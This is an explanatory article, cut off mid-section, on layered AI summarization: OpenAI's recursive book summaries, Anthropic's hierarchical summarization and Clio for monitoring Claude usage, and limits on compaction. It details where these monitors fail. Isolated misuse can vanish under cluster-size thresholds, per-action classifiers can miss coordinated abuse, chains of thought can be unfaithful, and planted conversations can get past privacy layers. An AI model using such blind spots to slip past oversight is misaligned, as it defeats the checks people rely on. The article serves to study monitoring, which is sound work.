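# AI systems that summarize in layers, and whether people can understand and audit the layers between

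## What a layered summarizing system is

A layered summarizing system is a chain of AI models in which each model condenses the output of the one below it. Each stage of the chain is a *level*. The first level takes in many *signals*, which are raw items such as conversations, log entries, camera frames or sensor readings. Each level makes its input shorter or more abstract, and the top level gives a short summary to a person or another model. The output one level passes to the next is an *intermediate representation*. The reader of the summary normally sees neither the signals nor these representations.

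Such systems exist because the bottom layer often holds far more text than anyone could read. On a modest scale, one method in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) condenses a parliamentary debate in three rounds: it summarizes each speech separately, condenses the speech summaries into four thematic ones (positions, issues, arguments and proposals), and then merges those four into a single account. AI companies apply the same arrangement on a much larger scale to records of how people use their models.

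### Basic vocabulary

Many of these systems rely on language models. A *language model* is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that produces text in response to text. *Training* means adjusting those numbers step by step to improve the outputs by some measure, and *fine-tuning* is further training for a narrower task. The model handles text as *tokens*, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Its *context window* is all the text it can draw on when it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, compares it to a working memory.

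Internally, the model works only with numbers. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists that people cannot easily decode. A *latent vector* is a list of numbers that a model has learned to use as an internal representation, although no person has assigned a meaning to any of its entries.

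### Text, named concepts and latent vectors

Intermediate representations come in three kinds. The most familiar is free text, such as the sentence "The opposition wants the vote postponed until the audit is finished." Anyone who knows the language can read it, and the level that produces it can include or omit anything.

Named concepts are more rigid, because people must choose them in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. A first network scores ten clinical features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second network then predicts the severity of the disease from those ten scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that score and see how the prediction changes. However, a feature missing from the list has no score of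 its own.

A latent vector might begin 0.13, −1.72, 0.04 and continue for hundreds or thousands of entries. It can carry a lot of information in a form that suits the next model, but a person who looks at it learns nothing. Translating it into human language may not always be possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allows for concepts inside a network that have no natural human description. One system can also mix the three kinds, for instance by turning camera frames into vectors, vectors into concept scores, and scores into a written report.

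### OpenAI's book summaries of 2021

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2021) describes an early system with all the features of the layered design. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning GPT-3, its language model at the time, to summarize whole books, mostly novels. GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly five pages, while the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

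The solution was to summarize each book in rounds, arranged as a tree. A fixed program cut the book into about 200 sections of some 600 tokens, and the model summarized each section in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarized each group, producing about 20 second-level summaries per book. Two more rounds usually left a single summary of the whole book. Each round was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. The program also gave the model as many preceding summaries from the same round as would fit, to give it some idea of what had happened earlier in the story.

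OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented summarizing novels as a test of scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI on work that is too long or too hard for them to judge directly. To train the model, paid labelers first wrote example summaries for it to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries and picked the better one, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then pushed the summarizer toward summaries that the second model scored highly.

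Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to summarize it, which is over 50 times as long as they spent on a single step of the tree. To judge one step, they had to read only the model's input for that step, which was either a few pages of the book or a dozen short summaries.

This efficiency depended on having labelers judge each summary against its direct input rather than the part of the book it covered, which matters for any system built the same way. At the upper levels, labelers were therefore checking summaries against the model's own earlier output. If a low-level summary said the wrong couple had married and the next level repeated the error accurately, the second summary could still get full marks. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the book, but the short context window was an obstacle, and the change would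 have complicated both their software and the labelers' task. They also found that labelers agreed less often when the input summaries were less coherent. Since input quality fell toward the top of the tree, human judgment was probably least reliable there.

For the final evaluation, the team used 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to have been in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were rated well below the human ones. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

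Some of those errors came from the division into sections. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The section didn't make this clear, so the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Other important matters never made it past the first layer of summaries. If love or resentment builds up through many small details, each detail may be too minor for its own section's summary, and the theme disappears although it runs through the whole book. Labelers complained that summaries mixed up characters and left out essentials. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Just moving the boundaries between sections changed the final summaries considerably.

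The system is no longer needed to summarize novels. Several of Anthropic's models accept a million tokens, nearly 500 times GPT-3's limit, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a long novel fits in a single pass. The layered method is still used for material that does not fit, or that a model handles poorly at full length. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) describe the current form, in which users instruct a general-purpose model at every step, with no special training. They add that repeated merging can amplify details the model has made up.

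### Four tests for an intermediate representation

The labelers in 2021 had to rate accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, because a summary could be good in one respect and bad in another. The same is true of any intermediate representation. Vectors add a fourth test, which is what the next level does with the information.

| Test | What it asks | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can a person read the representation at all? | Ask a reader to follow it without aids |
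| Faithfulness | Is its content true of the material below? | Compare its claims with that material |
| Sufficiency | Does it keep what a given question requires? | Try to answer the question from it alone |
| Causal use | Does the next level's output depend on the information in it? | Change the information and run the next level again |

A hypothetical factory shows how the tests can give different results. Sensors on each pump record temperature and coolant flow every second. One model turns each hour of readings into a short note, and a second model turns the notes from all the machines into a shift report for the plant manager. One night, the bearing of pump 4 heats up from 60 to 95 °C, stays there for eleven minutes while the coolant flow falls by half, and then cools. The same thing happened on the two previous nights.

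Suppose the hourly note is "Pump 4 ran hot because an operator closed a valve." The note is legible but unfaithful, because no sensor in this factory records valves or operators. Such a plausible but unsupported statement is a *confabulation*, and a clearly written note can still contain one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction explicitly for *chains of thought*, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. It counts reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, even when the reasoning is confused or wrong.

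Faithfulness is much harder to test in a chain of thought, because the underlying material is the model's own computation. An engineer can compare a note with a temperature log, but nobody can yet read a model's computation as a line of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites earlier findings that a plausible trace can omit or misrepresent the factors behind an answer. Named concepts have a similar weakness. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that identify birds, and reports that a concept score can help predict the species without depending on the part of the bird that its name refers to. A latent vector makes no statements, so faithfulness becomes a question only when somebody translates it.

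Now suppose the note is "Pump 4 ran hot for a short time and recovered." This is legible and true, and it is enough for a manager who wants to know whether the pump is still running. An engineer deciding whether to replace the bearing needs the duration, the loss of coolant and the fact that this was the third night in a row, and the note contains none of them. The note covers only one hour of readings, so it could not have included the last fact, just as no single section of a novel can show a resentment that grows slowly over the whole book.

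Sufficiency therefore depends on the question, and including the question at each level helps. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and movie scripts and judged that the ordinary top summaries answered 10 correctly. When they reran the whole tree with the question included at every step, the number rose to 29. Sufficiency is also independent of legibility. Emmons and colleagues scored reasoning for "coverage", meaning whether it contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. When they deleted paragraphs from good reasoning, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed as legible as before. By their definition, a text in an unreadable code can still get the top coverage score if an expert who decodes it finds every step.

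Finally, suppose the note gives the temperature, the eleven minutes and the drop in coolant, and the shift report still reads "No significant faults." An engineer deletes the clause about the coolant, runs the second model again and gets the same report. On this evidence, the clause was readable, true and useful to a human engineer, but it made no difference to the level above. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction inside neural networks, between information that is present and information that later computation uses. It recommends removing or altering the information to see whether the later stages change as expected.

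Even checking whether a latent vector contains a particular fact takes some work. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a known fact from the vector, such as whether the coolant flow had dropped. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the fact can be recovered from the vector. Barez and colleagues caution that such methods generally provide no causal evidence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how much the information a probe can recover can differ from the information that affects the answer, using models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from vectors that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count, but replacing the corresponding vectors flipped the answer. An auditor who relied on probes alone would have misjudged which vectors mattered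 to the answer.

### What the reader has to take on trust

The plant manager can't apply any of these tests to the hourly notes, because the manager receives only the shift report. When OpenAI's system summarized a book, a typical tree held more than 200 summaries below the top one. A reader with access to the tree could often trace an isolated fact back to the original passage, which OpenAI rightly counted as an advantage of the method. Tracing helps less with omissions, because a missing theme leaves nothing in the top summary to trace.

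People also miss errors in records they can read. In a preliminary study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the work of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) and overlooked small errors with large effects. Condensing the record into broader steps made it less wordy but encouraged people to rely on the agent too much.

A level can also be wrong when the level below it is correct. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested whether agents can sort scattered records into a hierarchy, and error rates were higher for the upper groupings than for the lower ones in all three families of tasks. In the family built from software design proposals, agents recovered 96% of the lower-level groups, but 596 of 1,250 outputs had errors only in the upper grouping, so checking the lower groups would not have revealed them. In one case, an intact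 proposal about storage was placed under applications.

A determined reader could at least have looked in those folders. When the levels exchange latent vectors, the reader needs another model to translate the vectors into words, and then has to ask whether the translation is faithful and sufficient, and whether the next level used any of what it describes.

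## Summarizing many records in stages

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two layered systems that it runs on records of how people use its model Claude. Hierarchical summarization examines one user's activity at a time for signs of misuse, while Clio looks for patterns across many users. Most of what passes between their levels is ordinary text that a person with access could read, but people read very little of it because there is too much and the records are private.

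### Monitoring computer use

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. The company expected some kinds of abuse, such as spam and fraud, but knew it couldn't list every kind in advance. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system the company built to watch for the kinds it hadn't foreseen.

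The usual safeguard is a *classifier*, a model that sorts its input into categories. It scores how harmful a single interaction (one prompt and Claude's response) looks. The company can then calculate how often each user's interactions break the rules.

Scoring each click separately misses click farms, which click on advertisements so that advertisers pay for fake interest. A request to click a button might come from a click farm or from someone testing a website, and one click isn't enough to tell which. If a classifier gives each click a harm score of 0.02 out of 1, the average after ten thousand clicks is still 0.02, and no single click sets off an alarm. The score also leaves out what the user clicked on, so later levels can't detect the repetition.

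Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody foresaw, because developers train them on a list of known ones. Staff could look for new harms in the traffic that the classifiers let through, but there is far too much of it to read, and doing so would intrude on users' privacy.

Hierarchical summarization replaces the single score with text. At the first level, a language model reads one whole interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact prompt, to make the summarizer harder to attack.

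At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. The usage summary breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions for reviewers to check. The prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns one. Staff use the tiers to decide which cases to review.

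The prompt tells the model to flag clearly harmful use even if the list of harms doesn't cover it, which is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behavior it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic added this system alongside its existing classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a different harm. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a trade summary from August 2025, lists hierarchical summarization as a way to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations. Sumers and colleagues were also extending the system to advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

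### How much each level removes

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how strong the compression is. Suppose one user has 200 interactions of 100,000 tokens each.

| Level | Texts | Tokens per text | Total tokens | Compression from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 200 | 100,000 | 20,000,000 | – |
| Interaction summaries | 200 | 300 | 60,000 | about 333 to 1 |
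| Usage summary | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 to 1 |

The top-level summary is 1/20,000 the length of the interactions it covers. In OpenAI's book summaries, each round shortened the text only by a factor of five to ten. Levels are still needed with longer context windows, because a million-token window holds just 10 of these interactions at full length, while all 200 summaries together take up 6% of it.

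The final report has five tokens for each interaction, so it has to describe interactions in groups. If 180 of them consist of opening a page, clicking the advertisement and closing the page, one sentence can cover them all. A single purchase of dangerous chemicals gets a sentence only if the model rates it as important enough.

The first level removes most of the detail, which limits what the second can discover. If the interaction summaries read "clicked a button on a web page", the second level can still count the clicks, but it can't distinguish clicks on advertisements from clicks on test pages. A good interaction summary therefore has to include details that look unimportant on their own, in case they are part of a pattern.

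### Ratings of the summaries

Anthropic's staff compared interaction summaries with the original interactions, some from real use and some from internal tests. They rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (including everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", where "Mostly" allowed minor defects. Sumers and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were rated "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness. The summarizer was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

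If the same rates held in the example above, about eight of the 200 summaries would have serious inaccuracies and about four would have serious gaps. These errors would hardly affect a finding about 180 clicks, but an error in the one summary that covers the chemical purchase could hide the purchase completely. The system is therefore more reliable for repeated behavior than for isolated events, even when the error rate per summary is the same.

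There are no comparable percentages for the usage summaries. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of these summaries is "harder to measure" because they contain more abstract inferences about broad patterns. Reviewers read the usage summary first and checked some of the original interactions if it pointed to a possible violation. The team found the summaries to be "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns".

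They also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' judgments, measuring *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful) and *recall* (the share of truly harmful cases that the system flags), but they published neither number. Because reviewers went back to the originals only when the summary already looked suspicious, the procedure would have missed harmful activity whose summary looked harmless.

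Some outside evidence suggests that summaries help with monitoring. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and asked other models to detect the misuse. The monitoring models averaged 77% accuracy. Hierarchical summarization improved their performance by up to 13%, but Tian and colleagues still considered the monitoring unreliable. Most runs took only 8 to 10 steps, so the experiment tested how well monitors understand one short task, not whether they can find a pattern in hundreds of interactions.

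### Clio and patterns across users

If a click farm spreads its work over 200 accounts, each account's usage summary may look harmless. Anthropic's Clio can find such patterns because it groups conversations from many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that in September 2024 the system led staff to a network of automated accounts producing spam to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation in the network had broken the rules. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

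Clio first extracts *facets*, which are answers to fixed questions about each conversation. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns, but others, such as the topic, require a model. The answer to an open question is at most two sentences long and should contain no names or other identifying details. One example in the prompt is "The user asked for advice on how to fix a broken dishwasher."

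A second model then turns each of these short summaries into a vector of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors. A standard method called *k-means* groups the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. It places a center for each cluster, assigns every vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps.

Clio therefore goes from text to vectors and back to text. Authorized staff can read the summaries in a cluster and the cluster's label, but not the vectors used to group the summaries. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), differences in how Claude describes a behavior can split one topic across several clusters.

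*Hodoscope* (2026), a more recent system for detecting misbehavior by AI agents, writes much more uniform summaries. It reduces each action to two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt specifies generic phrases such as "run the test suite", so that the same action in two software projects gets almost the same summary. This should make similar actions easier to group, but the first level of summaries omits the details of each project.

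To label a Clio cluster, Claude reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should set the cluster apart from its neighbors. A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio groups the clusters themselves:

1. It turns each cluster's name and description into a vector and sorts the vectors into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters.
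2. For each neighborhood, Claude proposes broader categories.
3. Claude merges duplicate proposals from different neighborhoods.
4. Claude assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best.
5. Claude renames each category to match the clusters that ended up in it.

Clio repeats these steps until the top level is small enough to browse. The designers choose the number of levels *L*, and each level has (*n*<sub>top</sub> / *n*<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(*L*−1)</sup> times as many clusters as the level below it. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom (*n*<sub>base</sub>), 10 at the top (*n*<sub>top</sub>) and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)<sup>1/2</sup>, or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

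Tamkin and colleagues estimate that such a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 in 2024 prices. They assume 1,000 tokens per conversation, or 100 million in total. The summaries total 10 million tokens, the cluster labels 50,000, and the text produced for the hierarchy above them 600.

Their examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, show how summaries lose detail at higher levels. One user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. The bottom-level clusters were still informative, with the first conversation under deep philosophical questions and the second under technical guidance on language models. At the top level, both belonged to "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That label is readable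 and true of both, but a reader could not recover either topic from it.

### Group thresholds and rare cases

A cluster label can expose someone if all the conversations in the cluster are theirs. Neighbors could probably identify the owner from a label about the bankruptcy of a bakery in a small town. Clio therefore discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations. As a final check, a model reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

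However, the size rule also removes rare events that matter. One person's divorce and one person's plan for an attack both form small clusters, so the rule removes both. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Removing the threshold would solve only part of the problem. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a lone dangerous one will often end up in a larger cluster on a related subject. If that cluster contains 1,000 conversations and the model that writes its label is given 50 of them at random, there is a 5% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Even then, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster, so it will probably leave the dangerous conversation out of the label.

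For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size thresholds and the final privacy check. This makes small clusters visible and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results back to individual accounts, although a single case can still disappear inside a large cluster. Classifiers judge each interaction separately, so they can catch one extreme request however unusual it is. A company that wants to find both isolated and coordinated misuse needs both clustering and classifiers.

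The conflict between privacy and rare events is sharper in systems with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google Research that resembles Clio but offers *differential privacy*. This limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any output. If *x* and *x′* are two datasets that differ by one conversation, *M* is the system and *E* is any set of possible outputs, then

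Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Take ε = 1 and a δ close to zero. Suppose that, without a certain conversation, the system would mention a dangerous topic in 1% of its runs. With the conversation included, it can mention the topic in at most about 2.7% of them. So a system with a strong guarantee cannot reliably report something that happened in only one conversation.

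Urania provides its privacy guarantee partly by adding random noise to the size of each cluster and skipping clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then writes its summaries from keywords on a preset list, not from the conversations themselves. Clio has no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues loosely compare its protection to *k-anonymity*, which requires every published group to contain at least *k* people. Anthropic can therefore choose how many rare cases to leave out, and its plans for outside research suggest it may leave out more.

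In 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. It also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) cites an attack from *CLIOPATRA* (2026) in which planted conversations get past Clio's privacy layers. Anthropic considers such attacks extremely difficult in practice.

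### How well Clio recovers topics

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand in 2024. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. At the higher levels, 97% of titles accurately described their contents.

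Each of these checks covers only one stage and could miss errors that build up between stages, so the team also tested the whole chain. They used 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, which Claude had written to fit 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to handle such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlapping categories.

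The test was easier than real use because the researchers gave Clio the correct top-level categories. It only had to match its own bottom-level clusters to them. When Clio also had to invent the top level, the team judged the results by eye and found most of them sensible, but many of the questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The test also didn't show how well Clio handles rare events, because each category contained nearly a thousand conversations on average.

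Clio now has users outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but received only the cluster descriptions and counts. Because nobody can read the conversations behind a result, misleading answers are hard to catch.

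The partners therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. This helped only partly, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat later produced misleading categories, and Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a problem with the wording.

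The accuracy figures from 2024 aren't enough to judge how far to trust these newer studies. Anthropic points out that they apply to questions about a conversation's topic, and that nobody had validated questions about Claude's behavior or the user's emotions. The Oxford group was studying how people feel while they use Claude. METR did its own check by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of software developers, and found that the two were correlated.

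Questions that ask for a judgment can also produce false findings. If the question is what Claude did wrong in each conversation, with no option to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. The labeling instructions add to this bias by stating that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Ordinary legal guidance may then reach the reader as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using such clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

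Even the sizes of ordinary clusters should be interpreted with caution. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation can belong to only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics.

Anthropic also still uses Clio internally. For example, clusters of real usage helped it generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks it used to test the preferences of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, according to the *Clio* entry in an outside index to the model's safety report.

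### Errors in the upper levels

Clio's vague top-level categories are consistent with *InfoOrgBench*, which found higher error rates for upper groupings. This November 2026 test measures grouping errors separately from information lost in summarizing, because agents must leave every record unchanged. In each of its 150 tasks, an agent sorts 36 to 60 short text files with meaningless names into folders and subfolders. The correct hierarchy comes from the original source. For example, a sentence from a meeting summary belongs to a section of that summary, and the section belongs to a meeting.

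The scoring compares three records at a time. Suppose two sentences come from one meeting and the third from another. The agent is right if its folders place the first two closer to each other than to the third. It makes a *conflicting* error if it pairs a different two, and leaves the relation *unresolved* if it doesn't separate the three. Records from more than one meeting test the upper level, while records from more than one section of the same meeting test the lower one.

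The researchers tested nine models, each with five *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its history). The best of the 45 systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 83.2 out of 100. The typical error rates below come from the 21 to 25 systems that have separate results for each level.

| Records | Upper groups | Lower groups | Upper-level errors | Lower-level errors |
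|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | Meetings | Sections | 62% | 54% |
| Software issue discussions | Main issues | Subtasks | 60% | 32% |
| Software design proposals | Responsible teams | Proposals | 13% | 1% |

The causes differ. With the meeting summaries, agents tended to sort by topic instead of by meeting. They opened nearly all the notes, yet 54% of their folders mixed notes from several meetings. In one task, the agent made a folder for each phase of a project, which was coherent but not what the instructions asked for. With the issue discussions, half of the outputs had no upper level. One agent created a separate top-level folder for each of 13 subtasks that belonged to two main issues.

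The design proposals were easier. Agents could recognize that three excerpts came from the same proposal because they discussed the same thing. But the proposals never named the team responsible, so to find the right team, agents had to infer how the whole project divided its work.

Higher reasoning effort did not improve the average score in the one system where the researchers tried it. It used 12% more tokens, and the score fell by 1.0 points, which is within the range of chance. The scores are an imperfect measure of quality, since a different arrangement of the same records might be just as useful to a reader. Another limit is that all the issue discussions came from the same three main issues.

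The preference for topics matters for monitoring because Clio also groups conversations by topic. This works well when many accounts do the same thing, as the spam network did. But if one person asks about a chemistry question, a delivery route and a rental contract as parts of a single plan, the three conversations will probably land in unrelated clusters. A usage summary of that person's account is more likely to connect them, provided the interaction summaries mention the details that link them.

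## How much a short summary can keep

When an interaction summary leaves out the detail that connects two of a user's conversations, the level above cannot recover that detail from the summary. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, gives a precise statement of this limit and the conditions under which it fails.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures information in *bits*. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The *mutual information* *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the average number of bits that *X* reveals about *Y*.

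Let *Y* be the fact of interest and *X* the raw data. One model writes a summary *Z*<sub>1</sub> from *X* alone, and another writes a second summary *Z*<sub>2</sub> from *Z*<sub>1</sub> alone. The *data processing inequality* then states that

*I*(*Y*; *Z*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

A summary can't reveal more about the fact *Y* than the material it came from. The second model saw only *Z*<sub>1</sub>, so anyone who has *Z*<sub>1</sub> learns nothing more about *Y* from *Z*<sub>2</sub>. The two summaries together therefore reveal exactly as much about *Y* as *Z*<sub>1</sub> alone. They must also reveal at least as much as *Z*<sub>2</sub> alone, so *Z*<sub>2</sub> can't reveal more than *Z*<sub>1</sub>.

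Suppose the coolant flow in the factory with the overheating pump drops on a random half of all nights. The sensor log shows whether it dropped on a given night, so the log carries 1 bit about that fact. If the hourly note gets the fact wrong 10% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits. If the shift report then misstates the note 10% of the time, the report is wrong on 18% of nights and carries 0.32 bits. A better model for writing the shift report could reduce this second loss, but a report based only on the note couldn't carry more than 0.53 bits.

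A short summary need not lose anything important. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) states that the two sides are equal exactly when the summary is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it keeps everything the data reveal about *Y*. An eight-hour shift produces 28,800 readings per sensor, but if the question is whether the coolant flow dropped, the single word "yes" is sufficient.

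The inequality also limits only the amount of information, not how easy it is to use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that, for anyone with limited time and computing power, changing how data are represented can reveal consequences already implicit in them. A manager may therefore learn more from a good summary than from the raw log.

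Finally, each model must work from its input alone. If the second model can open the sensor log, or knows something relevant from its training, its report may contain more about the coolant than the note did.

### When the question comes after the summary

Length also limits what a summary can keep, because a message of *B* bits can carry at most *B* bits about anything. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The 1,000-token usage summary in the earlier example can therefore hold at most 16,600 bits, or an average of 83 bits for each of the user's 200 interactions. Readable prose holds far less, because most sequences of tokens are not sentences.

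Even so, 83 bits would be plenty if the writer knew what the reader would ask, but usually the writer doesn't. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes that later questions often depend on details that seemed minor at the time, such as exact values, units, dates and rejected options.

A summary can need to be much longer when its writer doesn't know what the reader will ask. Suppose a log contains 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. If the writer knows which fact the reader will ask about, one bit is enough. If the reader could ask about any of them, a summary that always gives the right answer needs 1,000 bits. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) puts the extra length at roughly the number of bits needed to name the question. Here that would be about 10 bits, far below the actual difference of 999.

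*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, August 2026) gives a general way to calculate the true cost. The paper is about *compaction*, in which an AI agent replaces its working history with a shorter version, usually a summary, to stay within its context window. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do this automatically when the history grows too long. The agent often keeps the full transcript in storage, but the model continues from the summary.

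In principle, the agent could write a new summary from the full transcript for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would take about 26 minutes and cost $13 each time. So in practice the agent writes the summary before the question arrives.

They describe this as a game. An opponent chooses the history, and the compaction method writes a message of limited length. The model receives a question only after that, and has to answer it from the message.

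Computer scientists have studied the same situation for decades as *one-way communication*. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question that Alice doesn't know. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must answer from it. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen limit. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the minimum length of a compacted history equals this complexity. The proof is short because any method Alice uses to write the message can serve as the summarizer, and any method Bob uses to answer can serve as the model that reads the summary. Any summarizer and reading model can likewise serve as Alice's and Bob's methods.

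This lets agent designers use existing results about communication. A proven minimum summary length applies to every model, however capable, but a proven method is less useful because a language model may be unable to carry it out. The theorem also doesn't cover an opponent who reads the summary and then picks a question that can't be answered from it.

How much a summary can keep also depends on how it encodes its contents. Some agents only select what to keep and don't re-encode it, for instance when they delete old messages and keep others word for word. Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible error codes and the question is which of them occurred. Copying out the codes at 10 bits each can take up to 10,240 bits, while a table with one yes-or-no entry per code always takes 1,024.

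### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues measured a real compaction service against the theoretical minimum. They used membership questions, which are about whether a given item was on a list, because the minimum for these is known. For example, a user might ask an agent whether a project uses a certain piece of outdated code.

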